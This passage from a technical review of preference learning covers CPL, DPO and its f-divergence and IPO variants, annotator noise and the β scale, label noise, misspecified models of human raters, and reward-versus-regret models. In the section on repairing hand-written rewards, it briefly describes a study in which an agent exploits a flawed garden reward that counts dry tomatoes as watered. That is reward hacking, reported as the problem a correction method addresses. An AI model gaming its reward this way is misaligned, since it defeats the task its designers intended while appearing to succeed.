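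In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object to a different part of the model, the advantage A*, because it assumes that the agent will act optimally after the current action. Regret, as they define it, depends on what the agent's actual policy does afterward. In their example, a poor policy earns 10 by going to one state and the optimal policy earns 20 by going to another. If the data don't record which policy produced which clip, a learner that treats both as optimal finds the preferences contradictory and attributes the contradiction to chance in the environment. Their method labels each clip with the policy that produced it and adds a term for how far that policy will later depart from the optimal one.

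The objection is sound if raters know which agent they are watching. Someone who sees only a short clip may not know what the agent would do next, and then neither score clearly describes their judgement. *SP3O* (2026) questions the regret model's assumption that raters know the advantages or can estimate them. It uses a preference model that falls between summed reward and regret, which requires raters to know less.

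### How CPL performed

The main experiments in the CPL paper used simulated raters. Hejna and colleagues took six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and picks objects from bins. For each task, they trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 attempts and cut them into 64-step clips. An agent that succeeded every time then supplied the preferences. They compared CPL mainly with P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning to the recorded data.

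One dataset had 20,000 clips and one comparison for every two clips. CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when given numerical descriptions of the scene, but performed about as well as P-IQL when given camera images. A second dataset had 2,500 clips, with comparisons between every pair. CPL then beat P-IQL on four of the image-based tasks and tied on a fifth. Hejna and colleagues also tried PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm common in language-model training, but it did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million additional steps of experience.

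These results show that CPL learns well from raters who match its assumptions. The preference labels came from regret estimates made by Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy. The experiments therefore could not show whether people's judgements also match those assumptions.

A smaller set of experiments started from human judgements. It used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour from simulated robots, where scores near 100 correspond to expert performance. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 human comparisons. These were too few for CPL alone, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict which of two whole clips the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label the rest of the data.

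| Robot and data | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert behaviour | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay of earlier training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert behaviour | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay of earlier training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The Preference Transformer also learns a reward model first. CPL clearly won on one dataset, roughly tied on another and did badly on the Walker replay data. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker preferences may not follow the regret model, because they came from a single user who applied rules planned in advance. That may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the result and did not test it. Results from four datasets, with a learned predictor between the person and the policy, are not enough to show how well the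 rater model fits people.

Later work has kept different parts of the approach. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) bases a safe control method on the version of CPL with a reference policy. *PAWS* (2026) drops the direct substitution and instead learns an advantage function first, then fits the policy to the recorded clips, weighting each clip by the exponential of its estimated advantage.

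### Is entropy essential?

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, sort the many variants of DPO by data, learning framework, the constraint that keeps the model close to its reference, and model properties such as a bias towards long answers. Work on the constraint shows that DPO can be derived from weaker assumptions than the maximum-entropy form.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaced the KL penalty with a general f-divergence, Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where f is a convex function. Different choices of f penalise different kinds of departure from the reference. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

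r(x,y) = λ f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels between two answers, just as log Z(x) did. For DPO's penalty, f(u) = u log u and f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives the log-ratio again. The forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies, has f′(u) = −1/u. This also gives a loss on comparisons, but the best policy is no longer an exponential of the reward.

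The two penalties lead to different policies from the same human choices. Suppose there are only two answers, both equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards differ by 3, and λ = 1. The policy gives the better answer 95% of the time with DPO's penalty and 86% of the time with the forward KL penalty.

Wang and colleagues require a divergence whose f′ is invertible and undefined at zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. The chi-squared divergence doesn't meet this requirement because it can reduce a bad answer's probability to exactly zero. A probability of zero doesn't show how bad the answer is, so one can't recover its reward from the policy.

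Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and drew 25 responses to each test prompt. DPO's usual penalty gave the highest accuracy on the preference data, 67.2%, but also the least varied responses, with an entropy of 12.25. The forward KL penalty raised the entropy to 13.01, but accuracy fell to 54.3%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, stayed close to the usual penalty in both accuracy (66.8%) and entropy (12.31).

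*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) extends the class further by showing that f need not be convex. For the substitution to work, the slope f′(t) must fall to minus infinity as t approaches zero. To keep training from reducing the probability of the answers in the data, f must also reach its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. DPO's function meets the first condition but not the second, because its minimum is at about 0.37.

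For language models, the entropy form is one of several penalties that work. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) relaxes the other assumption, that human choices follow a logistic curve, but still penalises the policy with a divergence. Its guarantees apply when the policy class contains the best policy exactly. The two assumptions are harder to separate in CPL, because another regulariser would change V* and therefore which clips the raters are assumed to prefer.

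### When DPO and two-stage training part ways

DPO and two-stage training share an optimum if raters follow the logistic rule, data are unlimited, the networks can represent any reward or policy, and training finds the best solution. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that they also need a good enough reference policy. In the notation used here, with s = 1, their condition for every pair is

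log(reference odds of the preferred answer) > −(reward gap)/λ.

This is the condition for the best penalised policy to favour the answer people prefer. The earlier example violates it at λ = 1, because the log reference odds are log(1/4) = −1.39 and the reward gap is log 3 = 1.10. Yang and colleagues claim that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if the condition holds for every pair. When it fails, they argue, two-stage training converges to a policy that favours the rejected answer, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely.

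The "only if" half of the claim depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Yang and colleagues' proof counts only the judgements in favour of the preferred answer. If one rater in four chooses B and those choices are counted too, DPO's loss is lowest at the same 43% as before. If every recorded choice favours A, the loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely, even with a good reference. Fitting a reward model to the same data would also push the reward gap towards infinity. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's substitution is valid whether or not their condition holds. The condition therefore identifies when a poor reference outweighs people's preferences, which can happen under both methods.

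They report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at λ = 0.1. The log reference odds in this test had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the rewards shifted them by only 0.20 on average. Log-probabilities add up over every word of an answer, so differences in length alone can produce large gaps. The scale of the rewards also looks doubtful. A shift of 0.20 at λ = 0.1 means an average reward gap of 0.02, and for a gap that small the logistic rule predicts that raters pick the better answer only 50.5% of the time. But even an average gap of 1 would shift the log-odds by only 10, which is still well below the standard deviation of 46.69.

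Yang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the reference model. They trained the same model on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. A language model judged the results on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with a correction for length. DPO's win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, respectively. A variant that requires a larger margin when the reference gives the answers low probability reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. A bad reference clearly hurts DPO and a margin helps, but the experiment didn't include two-stage training, so it doesn't show that DPO and two-stage training react differently to a bad reference.

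A firmer reason to expect a difference is that a real network cannot set the probability of every answer independently, since changing its parameters to favour one answer also affects others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can express, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The resulting policy can reverse some preferences or earn less expected reward than the starting policy, even when that policy covers all answers equally.

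A reward model can also be too limited to represent what people want, so the two-stage route isn't always better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods theoretically and finds that either can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is more limited. It also finds that, with finite data, two-stage training can need far fewer comparisons than DPO to recover the true reward when that reward depends on only a few features.

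## What does the temperature measure, and what happens when it is set wrong?

Comparisons alone cannot measure the annotator noise scale s, because reward has no natural unit. If raters choose A over B 88% of the time, a reward gap of 1 with s = 0.5 fits this split exactly as well as a gap of 4 with s = 2, and more comparisons would not distinguish the two.

Measuring s requires a unit of reward from outside the data. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) get this unit by assigning a person a known reward function. They ask the person to give feedback as if that reward function were their own, then find the value of 1/s that best predicts the answers. They acknowledge that this assumes a person can take on an assigned goal. It also assumes that people make as many mistakes with assigned goals as with their own.

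In DPO, the same ambiguity affects β, which equals λ/s. The margin Δ = log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen answer w and away from the rejected answer l. The DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ. If 73% of raters prefer A, the best fit is βΔ = 1, which means a margin of 10 at β = 0.1 and 2 at β = 0.5. Both models predict the same 73% preference, though the first has moved much further from its reference. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether β is badly chosen. Kruzhilov points out that trying several values of β does not help either, because a change in β could represent a change in annotator noise or in the scale of the rewards.

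### β also changes the size of the training steps

Kruzhilov found a further complication. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

−β × logistic(−βΔ).

Training starts with Δ = 0, where the slope is −β/2. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope, so halving β halves the first step. In Kruzhilov's experiments, the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% while β varied by a factor of 20.

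With a fixed learning rate and training time, a model trained with a very small β barely moves from its reference, even though the usual advice is that a smaller β lets it move further. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on the public preference dataset HelpSteer3 with 14 values of β. The table shows results for six of these values, each measured at the point in training where the model best predicted held-out preferences.

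| β | KL divergence from the reference, per token | Mean margin Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

Kruzhilov explains the peak by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below some tolerance τ. Setting β × logistic(−βΔ) equal to τ gives a final margin of

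Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

If β is at most 2τ, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the model never moves. The margin is largest at about β = 4.6τ and shrinks beyond that. The observed peak implies a τ of about 0.0006. Since Kruzhilov chose τ to match the peak, the peak's position is not evidence for this explanation, but the rise and fall on either side have the predicted shape. The lower boundary is not as sharp as predicted, since the run at β = 0.001 should not have moved but reached a divergence of 0.35.

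Most engineers will not see this slowdown, because they train language models with optimisers such as AdamW, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradients and so cancel the factor β. With AdamW, Kruzhilov saw it only when β was around one in a million, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2.

Because the DPO loss depends on βΔ, two runs can have the same loss but very different margins. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate, using plain gradient descent on the UltraFeedback dataset. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one model's KL divergence from the reference was about three times the other's, and their win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. An engineer who picks β by comparing DPO losses could therefore choose badly.

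Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, so that the loss is zero when Δ is zero. This doesn't change the best policy, but it removes β from the size of the first step and makes runs with different margins easier to tell apart. The new objective is no better than DPO with a well-chosen learning rate, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim it is. In eight paired runs on HelpSteer3, benchmark scores did not differ significantly.

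### When a wrong temperature does no harm

Suppose that raters have one true noise scale and that an engineer assumes another. With plenty of comparisons and no other constraint on the rewards, the fit gives

fitted gap = true gap × (assumed s / true s).

The fitted gaps are too small if raters are noisier than the engineer assumes, and too large if they are more careful. For example, a true gap of 2 at temperature s = 2 produces a 73% majority, from which an engineer who assumes s = 1 would infer a gap of 1.

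An error of this kind multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which answer is best. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove a more general result for tasks with many steps. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive constant, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, with discounting, on leaving.

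*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that an observer who learns from a person's behaviour using the maximum causal entropy model still recovers the right order of policies if the entropy weight is wrong. This holds even if the size of the error in the weight depends on what the person wants. The right order is not guaranteed under any other kind of misspecification. The results for Boltzmann-rational behaviour are similar.

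These guarantees cover how policies rank by expected reward, which is all that matters to an agent that simply maximises reward. Language-model training also penalises departure from the reference policy, with a weight λ that is set separately from the reward's scale, so the size of the reward gap matters too. In the earlier example, the true gap is 2. If λ = 1 and the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the best policy for the true reward produces the better answer 88% of the time, and the best policy for the fitted gap of 1 does so 73% of the time. If the engineer had assumed s = 4, the fitted gap would be 4 and the policy would produce the better answer 98% of the time. The ranking is right in all three cases, but the trained model's probabilities depend on the assumed noise. A later section considers how sharp those probabilities become.

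### When noise differs between comparisons

A single noise scale s cannot be right if people judge some things more reliably than others. A rater can quickly see whether an answer reads well, but may have to look things up to know whether it is accurate. Suppose some pairs of answers differ only in style and others only in accuracy, that the true gap is 1 in both cases, and that the noise scale is 0.5 for style and 2 for accuracy.

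| Quality | True gap | s | Raters who choose the better answer | Gap fitted with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 2 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 62% | 0.5 |

A fit with one temperature treats the difference in agreement as a difference in value, so style counts four times as much as accuracy. This can reverse a decision. An answer that is better than its rival by 3 in accuracy and worse by 1 in style is ahead by 2 in true reward but behind by 0.5 in fitted reward (3 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −0.5). More comparisons would only make the wrong weights more precise, and a different single value of s would not help, because it would multiply both fitted gaps by the same number.

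Differences between raters cause a milder distortion. Suppose half the raters have s = 0.5, half have s = 2, and everyone judges the same pairs by the same rewards.

| True gap | Careful raters | Careless raters | All raters | Gap fitted with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 1.79 |
| 4 | almost 100% | 88% | 94% | 2.76 |

The fitted gaps are in the right order, but quadrupling the true gap multiplies the fitted gap by only 2.5. Careful raters are almost unanimous once the true gap reaches 2, so beyond that point the fitted gap depends mostly on the careless ones. If a model adds up fitted gaps from different qualities, three true advantages of 1 come to 3.3 and outweigh a single true advantage of 4. Methods that give each comparison its own temperature, or estimate it from response times, are meant to correct such errors.

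### When something else fixes the scale of the rewards

A global error in s also matters when the fit can't rescale the rewards to compensate. Suppose a robot considers only two possibilities, that a person values A over B by 3 or that they value the two equally. It sees the person choose A twice and B once. If the person's noise scale is really 3, the choices have a probability of 0.144 under the first possibility and 0.125 under the second, so they are slight evidence that the person prefers A. A robot that assumes s = 1 calculates 0.043 and 0.125. It can't explain the choice of B by reducing the gap to 1, so it concludes that the person probably values the two equally.

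Ghosal and colleagues studied this situation in simulated grid worlds, where the reward depends on the colours of the squares an agent visits. Their robot chose among 1,000 candidate rewards. It first received 20 pieces of feedback for calibration, five for each of four known rewards, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more. They compared three settings of the rationality coefficient 1/s: a default of 1, the value fitted in calibration and the true value. When the simulated person was very noisy, the robot behaved much better with the fitted value than with the default, and about as well as with the true value.

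Assuming too little noise did more harm than assuming too much. Ghosal and colleagues explain why with three short proofs:

- If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever noise scale the robot assumes.
- The less noise the robot assumes, the more confident it becomes in a few candidate rewards.
- If a person does make a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed 1/s rises.

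For example, suppose someone picks an option whose true reward is lower by 2. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 40% if the robot assumes s = 5, 12% if s = 1, and 0.005% if s = 0.2. With s = 0.2, this one mistake is almost enough for the robot to rule out the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise assuming too much noise when in doubt. This makes sense for a robot that weighs a fixed list of candidates, because it then hedges. The advice doesn't carry over to DPO, where the reward scale is free. For the same λ, a larger assumed s means a smaller β, so the target policy moves further from the reference. A cautious engineer using DPO would raise β.

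#### Combining several kinds of feedback

A robot might learn from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops at once. Each has its own noise scale s, but all three depend on the same rewards, so one default value can't suit them all. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with s = 10 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 0.1 for comparisons. A robot that assumed s = 1 throughout gave too much weight to the demonstrations and too little to the comparisons. Most of the harm here came from asking the wrong questions, because the robot underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons. In another simulation, where the robot overestimated the reliability of every kind of feedback, misinterpreting the answers did more harm.

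The best kind of feedback to request also depends on how noisy the person is. When there is little noise, a demonstration is the most informative because it picks out one course of action among many. A very noisy person chooses almost at random among them, and most of them reveal little. A comparison can then be more informative, even if the person is equally noisy when making it, because the robot can pick two options that make the choice between them informative.

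In a user study, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery, to make that feedback worse. Fitting the noise scale on four rewards improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations, and helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Because the study was small and deliberately made one kind of feedback worse, it shows that the problem can arise with real people but not how common it is.

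#### Correcting a reward that someone has written

A hand-written reward also sets the scale. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from such a reward and use comparisons to learn a correction to add to it. Their loss penalises large corrections in some cases. If raters are noisier than assumed, the reward gaps that best fit the comparisons are too small, while behaviour that nobody has compared keeps its hand-written reward.

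In one experiment, an agent was supposed to water all the tomatoes in a simulated garden, but its written reward counted dry tomatoes as watered when it visited the sprinkler. The method being tested assumed a temperature of 1, while the simulated raters had a temperature of 1, 1.1 or 2. Raters who would label a pair correctly 90% of the time at 1 would do so only 75% of the time at 2. The agent did as well at 1.1 as at 1, but worse at 2. We can't tell how much of this loss came from the wrong assumption, because noisier labels also contain less information. Giving the method the correct temperature and the same noisy labels would separate the two effects.

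### Why a single label can look like certainty

The examples so far have mostly assumed that we know the share of raters who prefer each answer. In real preference data, often only one person has judged a pair, so the observed share is either 0% or 100%.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, write DPO's odds formula in terms of the margin, which shows why this matters. If a share q of the labels favours A, the loss for that pair is lowest when

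βΔ = log(q/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is 1.1 when q = 75%, 4.6 when q = 99%, and infinite when q = 100%. With a single label, increasing the margin always lowers the loss, even if a second rater would have been just as likely to choose the other answer.

The same formula shows that rare errors matter most when the gap is large. If 1% of labels are flipped by accident, a true log-odds of 1 becomes 0.98, but a true log-odds of 7 becomes 4.5. It is hard to estimate the size of a gap from near-unanimous data, because large gaps of different sizes produce almost the same labels.

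In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) base an objection to DPO on this point. If every label on a pair agrees, the best policy under DPO never gives the rejected answer, however strong the KL penalty is set. They argue that two-stage training is less prone to this problem in practice because the reward model usually doesn't fit the comparisons perfectly. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model in the second stage.

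The argument is correct for a policy that can set each probability freely and trains forever. In a real network, conflicting labels on similar pairs limit each other's effect, and training stops after a finite number of steps. These limits depend on the network and the training schedule, though, not on what the raters expressed.

Azar and colleagues' alternative is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). For a pair with chosen and rejected answers, its loss is

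(Δ − 1/(2β))²,

where β now stands for the strength of the penalty alone. The loss is lowest at a finite margin, so one label can no longer push the model indefinitely. If a share q of the labels favours A, averaging the loss over both kinds of label gives a best margin of (2q − 1)/(2β). The table compares the two methods at β = 0.1.

| Share of labels for A | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under IPO |
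|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | unlimited | 5 |

IPO achieves this by giving up the link between margins and log-odds, so if raters do follow the logistic rule, its margins aren't proportional to reward gaps. A 99% majority and a unanimous vote have almost the same target, although the reward gap behind the unanimous vote may be far larger. IPO limits the damage from treating a label as certain, but it still gives every pair with a single label the same target of 5, because the label doesn't record whether the chosen answer was slightly or vastly better.

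IPO and DPO also respond differently to β at the start of training. Their initial slopes, derived from Kruzhilov's list of variants, are −1/β for IPO and −β/2 for DPO. Under plain gradient descent, halving β therefore doubles IPO's first step and halves DPO's. Comparing the two methods at the same β and learning rate would provide little evidence about which objective is better.

Another variant in Kruzhilov's list, conservative DPO, keeps the logistic curve but assumes that each label is wrong with some probability ε. The best value of βΔ for a single label is then log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 if ε is 10%. This also prevents unlimited margins, but someone must choose ε, and the same value may not suit every pair. Qu and colleagues instead weight the training examples. They prove that the right weights would undo the effect of label errors, but these weights depend on the unknown error rates. In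 practice, they learn the weights indirectly, by checking whether the model still prefers the same answer after the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back.

### When people are not just noisy

Noise in a person's choices can help an observer learn what that person wants. Someone who never errs picks A over B whether A's reward is higher by 1 or by 100, but a noisy person errs often when the gap is 1 and almost never when it is 100. An observer who knows s can therefore learn the size of the gap from the error rate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some simple problems an observer can learn nothing about the reward from rational behaviour but can identify it completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

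They found the same for several systematic biases. In 20 small random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards, they simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and too much confidence in their control over chance. For every bias except one modelled on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains, some strength of the bias made behaviour more informative about the reward than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70 of a possible 1.39 units of information, compared with 0.004 for one who planned seven steps ahead. The far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever the reward, whereas the short-sighted one overtook by leaving the road if speed mattered enough.

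The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality instead, inference became so poor that ignoring the behaviour could be better. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they never considered the large one further away. An observer who takes them for a noisy planner concludes that the large reward can't be worth much. An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

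Part of the damage may have come from the temperature. Chan and colleagues set their default observer's temperature to s = 0.1, which allows for few mistakes by the person being observed. Ghosal and colleagues later tested several of the same biases with a fitted noise scale. Fitting improved inference when the simulated person was short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were over-optimistic. Even with fitting, inference was in many cases far worse than with a correct model of the bias. A larger s lets the observer treat a systematic error as noise and learn less from it, which limits the harm but doesn't correct the error.

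A model can fit a person's choices well and still infer the wrong reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that when a person was extremely short-sighted, Boltzmann-rational behaviour under almost any reward matched their choices about equally well. Checking only how well the model predicted those choices would therefore not reveal the error.

#### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

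No model of human choice is exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applies a strict test, counting a model as robust only if the observer is guaranteed to recover a reward equivalent to the true one. Neither result shows that the reward will be badly wrong in a typical case.

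Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, obtain a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, when actions are continuous, they can always construct a person who is almost indistinguishable from the assumed model but whose behaviour leads to an inferred reward with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. In one example, it multiplies them by a billion within a tiny interval. Real people are unlikely to depart from a model in this way.

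The optimistic result rules out such cases by requiring the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate must never make them switch. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model,

where c is the smallest curvature of the log-probability. Improving the model of the person tightens this limit on the error.

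For logistic comparisons, the bound is less useful when the gap is large. If the reward parameter is the gap and s = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the better option. The factor 2/c is 8 when raters are evenly split and about 200 when 99% agree. The same small error in the model can therefore cause a much larger error in the reward when agreement is high, as with the 1% of flipped labels above.

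Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward, using grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. When they simulated biases, such as short-sightedness or underestimating how often a move goes astray, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, so the test could not show whether an imperfect model of the person distorts trade-offs between several values, such as style and accuracy.

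## Do people judge behaviour by its reward or by its regret?

The logistic rule turns a difference in scores into a probability, but it doesn't specify what the score is. For two answers to one prompt, the score is usually each answer's reward. For two clips of a robot or a vehicle, there are at least two candidates. If a method uses the wrong one, a perfectly consistent rater will look noisy, because some of the rater's choices will go against the assumed score.

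The first candidate is partial return, the sum of the rewards an agent collects within the clip. The second is regret, which CPL uses. Leaving out CPL's entropy bonus, let V*(x) be the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state x onwards. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(final state)].

Regret is zero if every action in the clip was optimal, and positive otherwise. Unlike partial return, it depends on where the agent started and ended up.

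*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses two clips of a fast-moving car to show how reward and regret can rank behaviour differently. In the first, the car heads towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car is already about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100.

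| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V* of the first state | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| V* of the final state | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Someone who judges by partial return prefers the first clip, in which nothing bad has happened yet, while someone who judges by regret prefers the second, because the driver did as well as possible. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers prefer the second.

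When outcomes depend on chance, regret can be defined as the sum of V*(x) − Q*(x,a) over the clip, where V*(x) is the expected reward from acting optimally from state x, and Q*(x,a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards. This leaves out luck, so buying a winning lottery ticket gives a high partial return but still adds to regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

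### The delivery experiment

To find out which score people use, an experimenter needs to know those people's rewards. Knox and colleagues assigned the rewards, as Ghosal's team did when measuring annotator noise. Their subjects, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, watched a delivery van move around a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the task. Each move earned −1 on ordinary road or −2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1.

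The instructions gave these rewards as dollar amounts. Subjects learned the rules by driving the van themselves, first on simple practice maps and then twice on the map used in the experiment. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could choose either clip or answer "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers, and all the answers of anyone who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

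They fitted both models with the logistic rule and gave each its own scale factor, which plays the same role as the noise scale s. They then measured the average log loss on held-out comparisons.

| Model | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither model predicted them well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving every recorded choice a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Some of the loss was unavoidable, since an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model that doesn't allow for ties.

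A second check didn't depend on fitting either model. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so partial return leaves out something that people take into account.

Knox and colleagues also used each model to learn rewards from the comparisons, then computed the best policy for each set of rewards. They called a policy near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced them more often. The dataset included pairs chosen only to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, that model did worse than random driving. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reached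 the same conclusions in a journal version (2024).

Both models use the logistic rule, so the experiment compares two scores within that rule and doesn't test the rule itself. It also doesn't test the entropy bonus in CPL's version of regret, because Knox and colleagues used ordinary optimal values. The results support CPL's choice of regret over partial return, but not its assumption that raters judge behaviour against a deliberately random policy.

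### What each kind of judgement can reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked whether judgements by reward or by regret would be more useful to an engineer. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all possible clips are enough to determine which policies are optimal. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, whether or not the rater makes mistakes, and that the partial return model can fail to be identifiable in three situations.

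The first case is when raters never make mistakes. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. A rater who judges by partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing with either prize, so their rankings don't show whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges by regret would reveal this, because with a prize of 11 they prefer even a losing gamble to the safe action. If raters judge by partial return but sometimes make mistakes, their error rates can also reveal it.

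Noise doesn't help in the second situation, where tasks can end at different times. Suppose a van gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches its goal. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, the van does better by never arriving. Yet this adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so comparisons between them don't change.

The third problem is that the discount factor has no effect on partial return when each clip contains only one action, as in most language-model training. Comparisons between these clips therefore can't show how much the rater cares about later rewards.

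### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on partial return have worked so well if people judge by regret. These methods fit a number to each step so that the totals predict which clip people prefer. When people judge by regret, the numbers that predict best are the optimal advantages, Q* − V*, which are zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The engineer then trains an agent on these numbers as if they were rewards.

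Mistaking exact advantages for rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal, because the advantages an agent collects can never sum to more than zero, and they sum to zero only if it acts optimally throughout. The mistake even makes learning easier, because each step's score immediately shows whether the action was good. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

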